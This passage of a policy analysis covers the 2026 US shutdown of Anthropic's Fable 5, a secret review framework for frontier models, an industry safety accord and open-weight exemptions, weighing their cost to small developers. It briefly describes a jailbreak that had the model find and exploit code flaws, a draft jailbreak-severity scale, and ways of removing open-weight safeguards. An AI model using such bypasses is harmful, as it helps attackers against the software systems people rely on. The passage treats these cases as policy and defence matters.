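Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to a person familiar with the company, Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier notice of a national security threat.

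White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting its consumer product before safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of discussion. Lutnick gave a broader reason. He feared that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could obtain the models, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.

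The two sides agree that they spoke before the order, when Amodei argued by telephone that the bypass was narrow. They disagree about what he heard and how serious the flaw was. Anthropic has published the more detailed case on the flaw's seriousness. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could produce an exploit in the one case where Fable had. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 security experts called for the order's reversal.

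Officials never published a comparable analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards can still leave a risk that officials consider too high, but a published evaluation would have been more convincing. Kessler also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

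### What the shutdown cost, and what it would cost a startup

On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. Four days later it lifted the controls, and Fable returned on 1 July after an absence of about 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints that the model had become worse at ordinary work.

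Lost sales are hard to infer from Anthropic's description of Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, because the model had been out for three days and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models. The shutdown lasted eighteen days, about 5% of a year, so it would have cost roughly 5% of annual revenue even if every sale had depended on the withdrawn models. The loss was presumably much smaller. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) found that the ban barely changed its central forecast, a stock market flotation at about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November.

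The possibility of another shutdown may matter more to investors. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return and seriously damage its reputation whatever the outcome.

Suppose the same order applied to a company with one product, $50 million in annual sales and enough cash to cover its costs for 60 days. It would lose about $2.5 million in sales and could use up 30% of its cash while it waited. Anthropic could still offer its customers Opus 4.8, but this company would have no other model to offer, and some customers who moved to a competitor would stay there. Anthropic's chief executive could also argue his case directly with the treasury secretary, and Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend while others worked on the safeguards.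 A startup of ten people could hardly negotiate and work on its safeguards at the same time.

### The terms of the settlement

Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, as DW reported.

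Anthropic went further in its own list. It promised the government expanded pre-release access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers working beside the evaluators. It also promised to set up joint research teams, give the government a "significant compute allocation" for testing, and monitor its main channels for reports of jailbreaks around the clock. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and illness. The expense would be minor for Anthropic, but a ten-person startup would need almost half its staff to provide that coverage.

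These promises bind only Anthropic, but it also said it would work towards a shared voluntary standard for frontier developers, and it wants regulation that applies equally to all of them. If that standard is based on Anthropic's settlement, a new frontier developer could face terms designed around the resources of a company worth nearly a trillion dollars.

### A severity scale written by large companies

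Anthropic is drafting part of this standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Software engineers have an agreed scale for the severity of vulnerabilities but not of jailbreaks, so a company and a government can disagree about whether the same finding justifies a shutdown. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical).

Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn it. Together, the scores set a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

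This last rule favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If other public models could do everything described in Amazon's report, as Anthropic says, the capability gain was zero and the finding that led to the shutdown would have scored CJS-0. The rule is still reasonable, because blocking a capability that attackers can get elsewhere protects nobody. But it shows how a company gains from writing a standard. The company can turn its own view of a disputed case into the general rule and choose procedures its engineers already follow, while other developers have to adapt.

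The same rule also helps developers behind the frontier. A small laboratory whose model is weaker than those already on sale would usually score low, even if the model were easy to jailbreak. A different provision could hurt open-weight developers, because assessors may raise the score if no fix is available soon, and nobody can fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Defenders of the arrangement reply that these companies have the relevant expertise because they run the classifiers, receive the reports of jailbreaks and know which fixes work, so a standard written without them might be useless in practice. Anthropic also published the draft, asked for criticism and invited other model providers to join. The large companies' expertise is a good reason to include them, but not to have them do most of the drafting. Small developers can email comments, while the Glasswing partners help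 write the text. Giving seats to small and open-weight developers would weaken Sacks's earlier accusation that Anthropic was using fear of AI to capture its regulators.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same policy. In late June, two White House offices asked it to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies took part. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

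OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it as a lasting policy, arguing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that such a process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders who need them. The company described its decision as voluntary, unlike the order to Anthropic. But a developer could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. The request came two weeks after the Fable shutdown, and Kessler later said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path in the president's executive order of 2 June.

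During the preview, OpenAI held back its most powerful model, Sol, and two cheaper ones, Luna, its lowest-priced model, and Terra, which performed about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. For a few weeks, a startup outside the approved group had to keep paying the old price while a competitor inside it could pay half. This could be a serious but brief handicap for a company that spends most of its revenue on model access.

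OpenAI also disclosed that, as part of its testing, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. This is a small sum for OpenAI, but it would double the cost of the $1 million fine-tuning project in the earlier example.

### Whether the case supports the concentration claim

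The government's heaviest known intervention was against Anthropic, one of the largest developers. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company's most recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic had also cooperated with government testers for nearly two years, but its size and connections did not prevent the order. OpenAI was the next company to face a restriction, while smaller developers could keep selling. An administration official said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that only future models above that level would have to go through the government.

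Amazon's part in the affair is weak evidence that a large company was using the government to raise a rival's costs. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, as Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) pointed out, so it was putting its own money at risk. Hellard, in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, adds that Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, and that its chief executive was concerned about frontier models in general.

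The shutdown may have helped smaller suppliers. French politicians called for less dependence on American models, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) suggested that foreign governments and companies might avoid building on them. Some of these customers could turn to local developers or to open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely.

The harm to small companies came mainly through their suppliers. Businesses that had built on Fable lost it overnight through no fault of their own, and had no part in the negotiations to restore it. Small developers also have reason to fear the precedent. Mayer Brown warned that any company selling cloud-based AI tools that find software flaws could receive similar treatment. Four members of the House asked Lutnick what standard he had applied, and whether he had tested other models, including open-weight ones,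 against it. They wrote in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that developers needed guidance on whether their own systems might face similar restrictions.

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which meant as early as December. A testing threshold based on capability will cover those companies whatever their size, and the smaller ones will have to go through testing with fewer engineers, less cash and perhaps no older model to sell while they wait.

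## The June 2026 US executive order and its unpublished review framework

President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's letter took Fable 5 off the market. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set a capability threshold above which the government would ask for early access to a model, and to design the review. They finished by 1 August. At the end of October the government refused to release the result, so small developers could not read the rules written under the order.

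The order was a change of direction for the Trump administration. On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded the AI order in which President Biden asked developers to perform safety evaluations. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes the administration's first year as a systematic dismantling of Biden's safety work. By May 2026, officials had seen how fast the models were improving and were negotiating with the leading laboratories.

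### What the order provides for

Agencies must develop classified tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides how high a model must score to become a "covered frontier model". He first consults the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency and, where appropriate, defence officials.

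This threshold does not depend on revenue, spending or computing power. A model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot run them on its own model. The developer can ask the government for a determination while the model is still in development, but the order sets no deadline for an answer.

If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. Besides testing the model, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure can use this controlled early access to repair their own systems first. The order calls for confidentiality, protection of intellectual property and precautions against dishonest insiders, which should reduce the visibility burden. But it also states that it creates no right enforceable in court,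 so a startup that asks to be a trusted partner and never hears back could not sue under the order.

Some provisions might help smaller organisations. Agencies must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The budget office must look for grant money for applicants developing AI that detects software flaws, which could help small security firms. The order also created a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, where government and industry coordinate to find and fix flaws. The government has not published the terms for joining it.

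The order's section on frontier models does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That protects small developers from the worst outcome calculated earlier, where a missing test result keeps a product off the market. However, the protection applies only to that section, and it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic.

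### How long the review can last

An unsigned draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If a model has a commercial life of six months, as assumed earlier, 90 days would take up half of it and 14 days about a twelfth. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called the shorter window the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight.

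The large laboratories wanted a short delay because they had their own covered models to sell. A short delay would also help any small laboratory that crossed the threshold later, so it is hard to see this particular victory as an attack on small rivals.

The public may have to wait longer than 30 days. Under the order, the government's window closes when the trusted partners get the model, and nothing limits how long they can have it before the public does. If they had it for three weeks, the public would wait 51 days, more than a quarter of the model's commercial life. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, instead describes the window as running up to 30 days before public release. In that case, the partners' access would have to fit within the same 30 days. A small developer can't tell which description is right without seeing the framework.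 The wait would hurt the developer less if it used the time to finish its own safety tests.

### The seven-page framework

Goryachev reports that the White House went through the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August. The AI Now Institute's list of companies with access also includes Microsoft and Nvidia. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, according to The Next Web. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still secret in September, as concern about AI threats grew.

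The public learned the framework's title and length only because a nonprofit sued for it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of the records the government found and withheld. They include a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and a seven-page draft executive order from May. The remaining 46 pages are emails and a Commerce Department letter that told AI laboratories which trusted partners the government had cleared to use a covered model before release.

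Those messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving partners five weeks before the framework's final date. The government also said it draws the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This suggests that early access depends on being an established customer of a large laboratory. A startup that was about to become a customer, or that bought access through a reseller, might never be listed.

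Bot Mutiny points out that the government's letter does not disclose what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. It is also unknown whether a fine-tuned version of a covered model needs its own review, what agencies do when they find a dangerous ability, and whether anyone can appeal. If fine-tuned versions do need their own review, the framework could affect hundreds of companies instead of a handful.

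The framework is seven pages long, which leaves little room for detailed tests, and the contents that Goryachev lists (a 30-day window, trusted partners and a classified threshold) all appear in the published order. The companies that saw the framework may therefore have learned little of commercial value. They know whether that is true, but developers that haven't seen it can't safely base their plans on a guess.

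### Why companies take part in a voluntary review

People at leading AI companies told Axios in May that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". The June shutdown of Fable 5 showed what such a step could look like. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a lot of permanent machinery, including benchmarks that the NSA administers.

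TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for vendors that work with federal agencies or bid for their contracts. An agency could prefer a supplier whose models had been reviewed.

These pressures are strongest for large companies, which have federal contracts and draw news coverage if they refuse. A small developer without government customers could probably skip the review at less risk, if its model was covered at all. If it misjudged the risk, it would face the same export controls with fewer resources.

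### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The coalition ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

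In the letter, ARI (2026) and its allies argued that secrecy "disadvantages the work of smaller and open-source labs". They warned that sharing a framework only with the largest companies could influence market structure, lead to regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some passages, but wanted it to disclose the standards, requirements and operating details. They also told Trump that Congress needed the text while it was writing its own rules for frontier AI.

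The letter gives no example of a smaller laboratory that lost money or cancelled a model, so it is weak evidence of harm, although its argument about who knows the rules is sound. Most of the signatories are advocacy groups and think tanks, which would not readily have this information.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it regards as abuses of executive power, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The group supports rigorous testing of frontier models, but it objects that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release and which customers get them, with no outside oversight. This overstates the order, since a developer can decline the review, though it fairly describes the approved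 customer lists in June.

In mid-September, the group narrowed its request to four sets of records: the framework, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides had reached an agreement that month. On 30 October, the government nevertheless withheld all 60 pages it had found. A week later, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

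### What two small businesses told the court

Tom Chavez, an investor who creates and funds startups in San Francisco, gave Protect Democracy a sworn statement, *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (Chavez, 2026). He says he has built companies under strict privacy laws in Europe and the United States and could plan for those laws because he could read them. He argues that published rules even create businesses, since someone can start a company that helps others comply. A secret regime, he says, "structurally favors incumbents over new entrants", because startups have no government-relations departments and the established participants already know what it contains.

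Arthur Rothrock's small legal software company, Legion LegalTech, sued over the June shutdown. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*, Rothrock (2026) explains that the company tunes its software to a particular model's behaviour, and that switching models midway sets development back by weeks. He must decide whether to take engineers off product development to build a backup in case the government suspends a model again without notice. He doesn't know whether his competitors are trusted partners and has found no way to apply. He also can't tell whether future rules will bar foreign nationals, which matters because all his developers except himself are in Canada. Like Chavez, he takes no position on how strict the rules should be.

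Neither man trains frontier models. Their companies buy access to other companies' models, so their statements show how uncertainty harms the large laboratories' customers, including startups, but not that secrecy keeps a small laboratory from competing with OpenAI. Chavez also told the court that he was about to finance two new AI companies and form a third. Secrecy may have made those decisions harder, but it had not stopped him from investing.

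### Does the secrecy matter below the threshold?

An unpublished rule can cost a startup money even if the rule does not apply to it. Consider a hypothetical startup that depends on one laboratory's model. A backup would cost it $200,000, and a sudden suspension without a backup would cost $1 million. Depending on the rules, the chance of a suspension this year might be 2% or 40%. The startup cannot read the rules, so it treats the two possibilities as equally likely.

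Without the backup, the startup's expected loss is then $210,000, the average of $20,000 and $400,000, so it spends $200,000 on the backup. If it could read the rules, it would buy the backup only when a suspension was likely, and would otherwise accept the expected loss of $20,000. Its average cost would be $110,000, so seeing the rules is worth $90,000 to it.

A large company with $50 million at stake would buy the same backup in either case, since even a 2% chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $1 million. Keeping the text secret would therefore cost the company nothing in this example. Secrecy hurts the startup because it is small enough that its best choice depends on the rule.

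Publishing the framework might not resolve Rothrock's uncertainty. The suspension that hurt him was imposed under export law, and a framework for voluntary review may not cover suspensions. If it doesn't, he would still have to pay for a backup. A public statement of when the Commerce Department will use export controls on a model could help him more.

Developers well below the threshold have little to plan for as long as they stay there. The Center for American Progress considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the clear leaders, and names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft among the other American companies developing frontier models. A developer of a small model for reading medical records has no obvious reason to care where the NSA sets the threshold, unless the framework also covers modified versions of covered models.

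Developers approaching the frontier have the most to lose. Such a company must raise money for a training run long before it has a model to submit, and its investors will ask whether the government will want 30 days with the model. The company cannot tell them how close to the threshold the model will be. A company that can pay for such a training run is hardly small by ordinary standards, but challengers like it would make the frontier market less concentrated. The coalition's argument is convincing for this group, even without figures. Reported plans to exempt open-weight models would make the group smaller.

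### The administration's case for secrecy

The administration presents the order as cyber defence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists protecting national security, military and civilian government systems first among the order's purposes. In the lawsuit, the government argued that unauthorised disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of commercial information, and the privacy of official deliberations and legal advice.

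There are good reasons to keep some of this material secret. From a published threshold, foreign governments would learn which abilities the NSA fears most, and perhaps which attacks American systems could not withstand. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. If the names of trusted partners were public, spies would know where to find an unreleased model and would target the partner with the weakest security. Laboratories might also stop handing over customer lists if a competitor could later obtain them by request.

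None of this justifies hiding the timetable or an appeal procedure, if the framework contains them. The government says it cannot separate any part of the 60 pages for release. A judge can check this claim by reading the documents in private, as courts sometimes do in such cases.

The government withheld the draft order from May, which it identified as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. It did so to protect deliberations and legal advice, without invoking national security. Knowing which statute the White House relies on would help a developer decide whether it may safely decline a review, but would be of little use to an adversary.

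### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate agreement about how the companies supervise their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump has called it "morally binding".

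Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had a large part in the AI industry pledge. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the idea came out of a conversation involving him. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that he pitched it at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft. The dinner took place the week before the signing.

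A regulated company drafted the rules, which is consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. As with the testing agreements, the direct costs fall only on the companies that signed, so the more plausible worry is that an industry writing its own pledge will choose duties it can easily meet.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but did not sign the accord. Both are far larger than most AI developers, so not signing doesn't show that a company is small or short of money. If two such important suppliers can stay out of the accord, signing is not yet a condition of doing business.

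### The Super Intelligence Force and its deadlines

Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to advance the policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on 12 February 2027.

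The task force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story about the task force's meeting on 3 December, does not mention the report. If the same 120-day period applies to the advisers, they have until February. Model control and accountability matters most for competition, because the recommendations could apply to six companies or to everyone who trains a model.

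One vice chair, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is also building a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders told "all SI companies" that they would not tolerate late notification, but a startup might not know whether it counts as an SI company.

The six signatories accepted dates for the accord's commitments at the December meeting. The last column below is an estimate of what the same step would mean for a ten-person startup.

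| Deadline | Commitment | For a ten-person startup |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | One or two employees, a tenth or a fifth of the staff |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A fee that may be largely fixed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls | Some weeks of a senior engineer's time |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Cheap to write, expensive to follow |
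| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | New directors, if the founders and investors fill the board |

The commitments are weaker than the dates suggest. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and the minimum standards are internal. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. In the 28 days after the meeting, a company could meet its December obligations by naming a team, signing a contract with an auditor and announcing a plan. This would cost a large developer very little, and its customers would learn little about whether its models are safe.

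### How a pledge could become a standard for everyone

Customers could extend the accord to other developers without any new law. Many large companies already refuse to buy business software from a supplier that lacks an independent report on its security controls, usually a SOC 2 report, so startups pay for the report even though no law requires it. Purchasing departments that already ask about security could also ask whether an outside auditor monitors the supplier's models. Asking would take almost no effort, and a small developer that has to answer "no" may lose the sale.

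Insurers have a similar motive, because they cannot easily judge the risk of an unfamiliar model. They may treat an audit or a board committee as a rough sign of care, and charge more or refuse cover to developers that have neither. Courts could reinforce this practice, because common industry practice can be evidence of what reasonable care requires. What the six companies do would then affect a lawsuit against a developer that had never signed anything.

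All of this is still a prediction. The accord was little more than two months old when the companies agreed their deadlines, and customers cannot ask for completed audits until some exist. Microsoft and Amazon have not joined, which also slows the process, since few customers would refuse to deal with both. Startups that build on a signatory's model might satisfy a customer by passing on that company's audit. If so, the expectation of an audit would push startups towards large suppliers and away from small or open-weight ones.

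Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering giving the accord legal force. If a law applied the accord's wording to every developer, they would all have to pay the costs in the last column of the table. The effect on small developers would depend largely on whether the law required evidence about the model or a particular company structure. A ten-person developer can run a published test and show customers the result, but it will struggle to maintain a monitoring team and an independent board committee for a model that few people use.

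## Open-weight models and the exemption for American developers

The White House framework does not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to Dahlkamp and colleagues after the August briefing for large AI companies. The exemption spares many of the developers that critics of testing want to protect, but it also leaves out the only models that nobody can withdraw after release.

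### Why testing fits open-weight models badly

CAISI's attempts to get past a model's safeguards are of little use if the model is open-weight, because users can modify or remove the safeguards, as PYMNTS points out. Problems found in testing are also much harder to fix. Anthropic restored Fable 5 by adding a classifier, but an open-weight developer can't rely on one, since users can run the model without it. The developer would have to remove the dangerous ability from the model itself or keep the weights private. If models had to pass the tests before release, the same finding could delay a closed laboratory by a few weeks but prevent an open-weight developer from releasing its model at all.

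It is also unclear which version the government should test. If developers published 1,000 fine-tuned versions of one popular model, CAISI would need almost 42 years to test them all at its average of two evaluations a month. Testing only the original would be practical, but someone could then train a dangerous ability into it and publish the result untested.

A volunteer project may have no lawyer to sign an agreement with the government and nobody with a security clearance. If it shares unfinished versions during development, it may also have no unreleased model to hand over. But few volunteers can pay for frontier training, so these problems matter mainly if the rule covers modified versions of existing models.

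### Why others think testing matters most here

The same facts support the opposite conclusion, because an open-weight developer's last chance to correct a mistake comes just before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once the weights are public, export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model, so one that passes in August could prove dangerous the following year, when copies will still be in circulation. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for these models, but also less conclusive.

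Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need the models too. If attackers use advanced AI, a company needs something comparable to find its own weaknesses, and many independent teams may notice flaws that one developer missed. The argument is a good one for software, where a maintainer can send a repair to every user within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that it holds in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years to organise.

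The disagreement is largely about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may depend on the danger. Extending the White House's cyber review to open-weight models would not address Amodei's biological example.

### What the exemption covers

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." It also provides that nothing in it should count as restricting open models after their release.

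The review also excludes Chinese open-weight models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. This was almost inevitable because the review depends on developers who want to stay on good terms with Washington. The exemption therefore affects American developers much more than Chinese ones. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the government intended to support American open-source AI, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested the administration might want more American open models.

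The exemption may not last. In *SCOOP*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal, Mitchell (2026) wrote that officials at the same briefing said an extension to open models was under consideration. The change that PYMNTS described eight days later would cover these models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. A developer would then lose its exemption just as its model became good enough to compete with the best closed ones. Because the text is secret, a developer outside the briefings can't check which version applies.

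### Who gains from it

An exemption helps only developers that the rule would otherwise cover. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted in August that open models did not yet match the top American ones. Most open-weight projects would therefore have fallen below the threshold anyway, and Axios' sources expected the rule to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. The exemption gives these projects some reassurance but saves them almost no money.

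The exemption is worth more to companies that might soon publish a frontier model, and several of them are very rich. Mitchell calls Nvidia a top American developer of open-weight models. Nvidia also sells the chips that customers use to run these models, so it can profit from a model it gives away. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary the week before the briefing. The meetings are consistent with successful lobbying, but they alone don't show that Huang asked for the exemption or obtained it.

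The exemption would cover any frontier model whose weights Meta published, but Meta's closed models could still be reviewed. Reflection AI, an American startup that aims to build open-weight frontier models, may have more at stake than Meta because it has no large, established business to support it during a 30-day wait.

Firms that build on open-weight models also gain, because new versions reach them without a government review. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the Fable 5 shutdown, could have kept using a model that ran on its own computers.

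But open-weight developers could also lose sales because of the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because they are "government-approved". Companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. If a small developer cannot volunteer for testing, it cannot earn a pass that might have reassured customers.

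The rule also gives companies an incentive to publish a frontier model's weights, since this takes the model outside the framework, even though it is the less reversible way to release it. A laboratory that earns its money by selling access is unlikely to give away its best product to save 30 days, especially when it can decline a voluntary review. The incentive would matter more if the review became compulsory, and would be strongest for companies that earn their money from chips or cloud computing.

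### The July letter

The exemption came eleven days after a public campaign for open weights began. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the launch prompted the letter that followed. The administration had been considering measures including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of copying American research.

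Twenty-five organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell, the open-weight developers Mistral, Reflection and Arcee AI, and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Google and OpenAI had signed by 27 July, when the trade news site PPC Land reported 77 signatories. The August version has about 270, including Amazon, the chipmaker AMD, SpaceX and the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, but not Anthropic.

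The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue against prohibition and against "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation abroad. They also want the government to give startups and researchers more computing power and to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, which would make testing cheaper for small developers.

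The letter's signatories favour rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That wording is compatible with testing before release if a dangerous laboratory result counts as a demonstration. If the harm has to happen first, the protection would come too late for the developer to keep the weights private.

Most of the signatories would make or save money from cheap, widely available models. Nvidia, AMD and Dell sell the hardware, and Amazon and Microsoft rent it out. Open weights give application companies such as Replit and Perplexity cheaper models and more bargaining power with OpenAI or Anthropic. The investors own shares in startups that have to buy access to models. These interests explain why both very large companies and tiny startups signed the letter, but they don't make its argument about competition wrong.

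OpenAI's position is less obvious. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But OpenAI already had an open model, and its spokesperson said that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness". Signing also required little of a closed laboratory, since the letter does not commit anyone to publishing weights.

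### Anthropic's answer

Amodei replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

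He also asked for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He said that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing," but spoke favourably of industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

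Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disagreed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and wanted tests to determine how much extra risk open models carry. He also mentioned methods that might make them safer, including modular training, which Anthropic and AE Studio have researched. He wrote that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective, which he thought possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

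All three measures would help Anthropic's business. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation makes its models harder to imitate. Compulsory tests would delay the open-weight models that come closest to matching its own. Customers were still paying Anthropic premium prices in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), so a cheap, nearly equal model threatened its business. The Next Web reports that the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, which gave Anthropic a commercial grievance against Moonshot.

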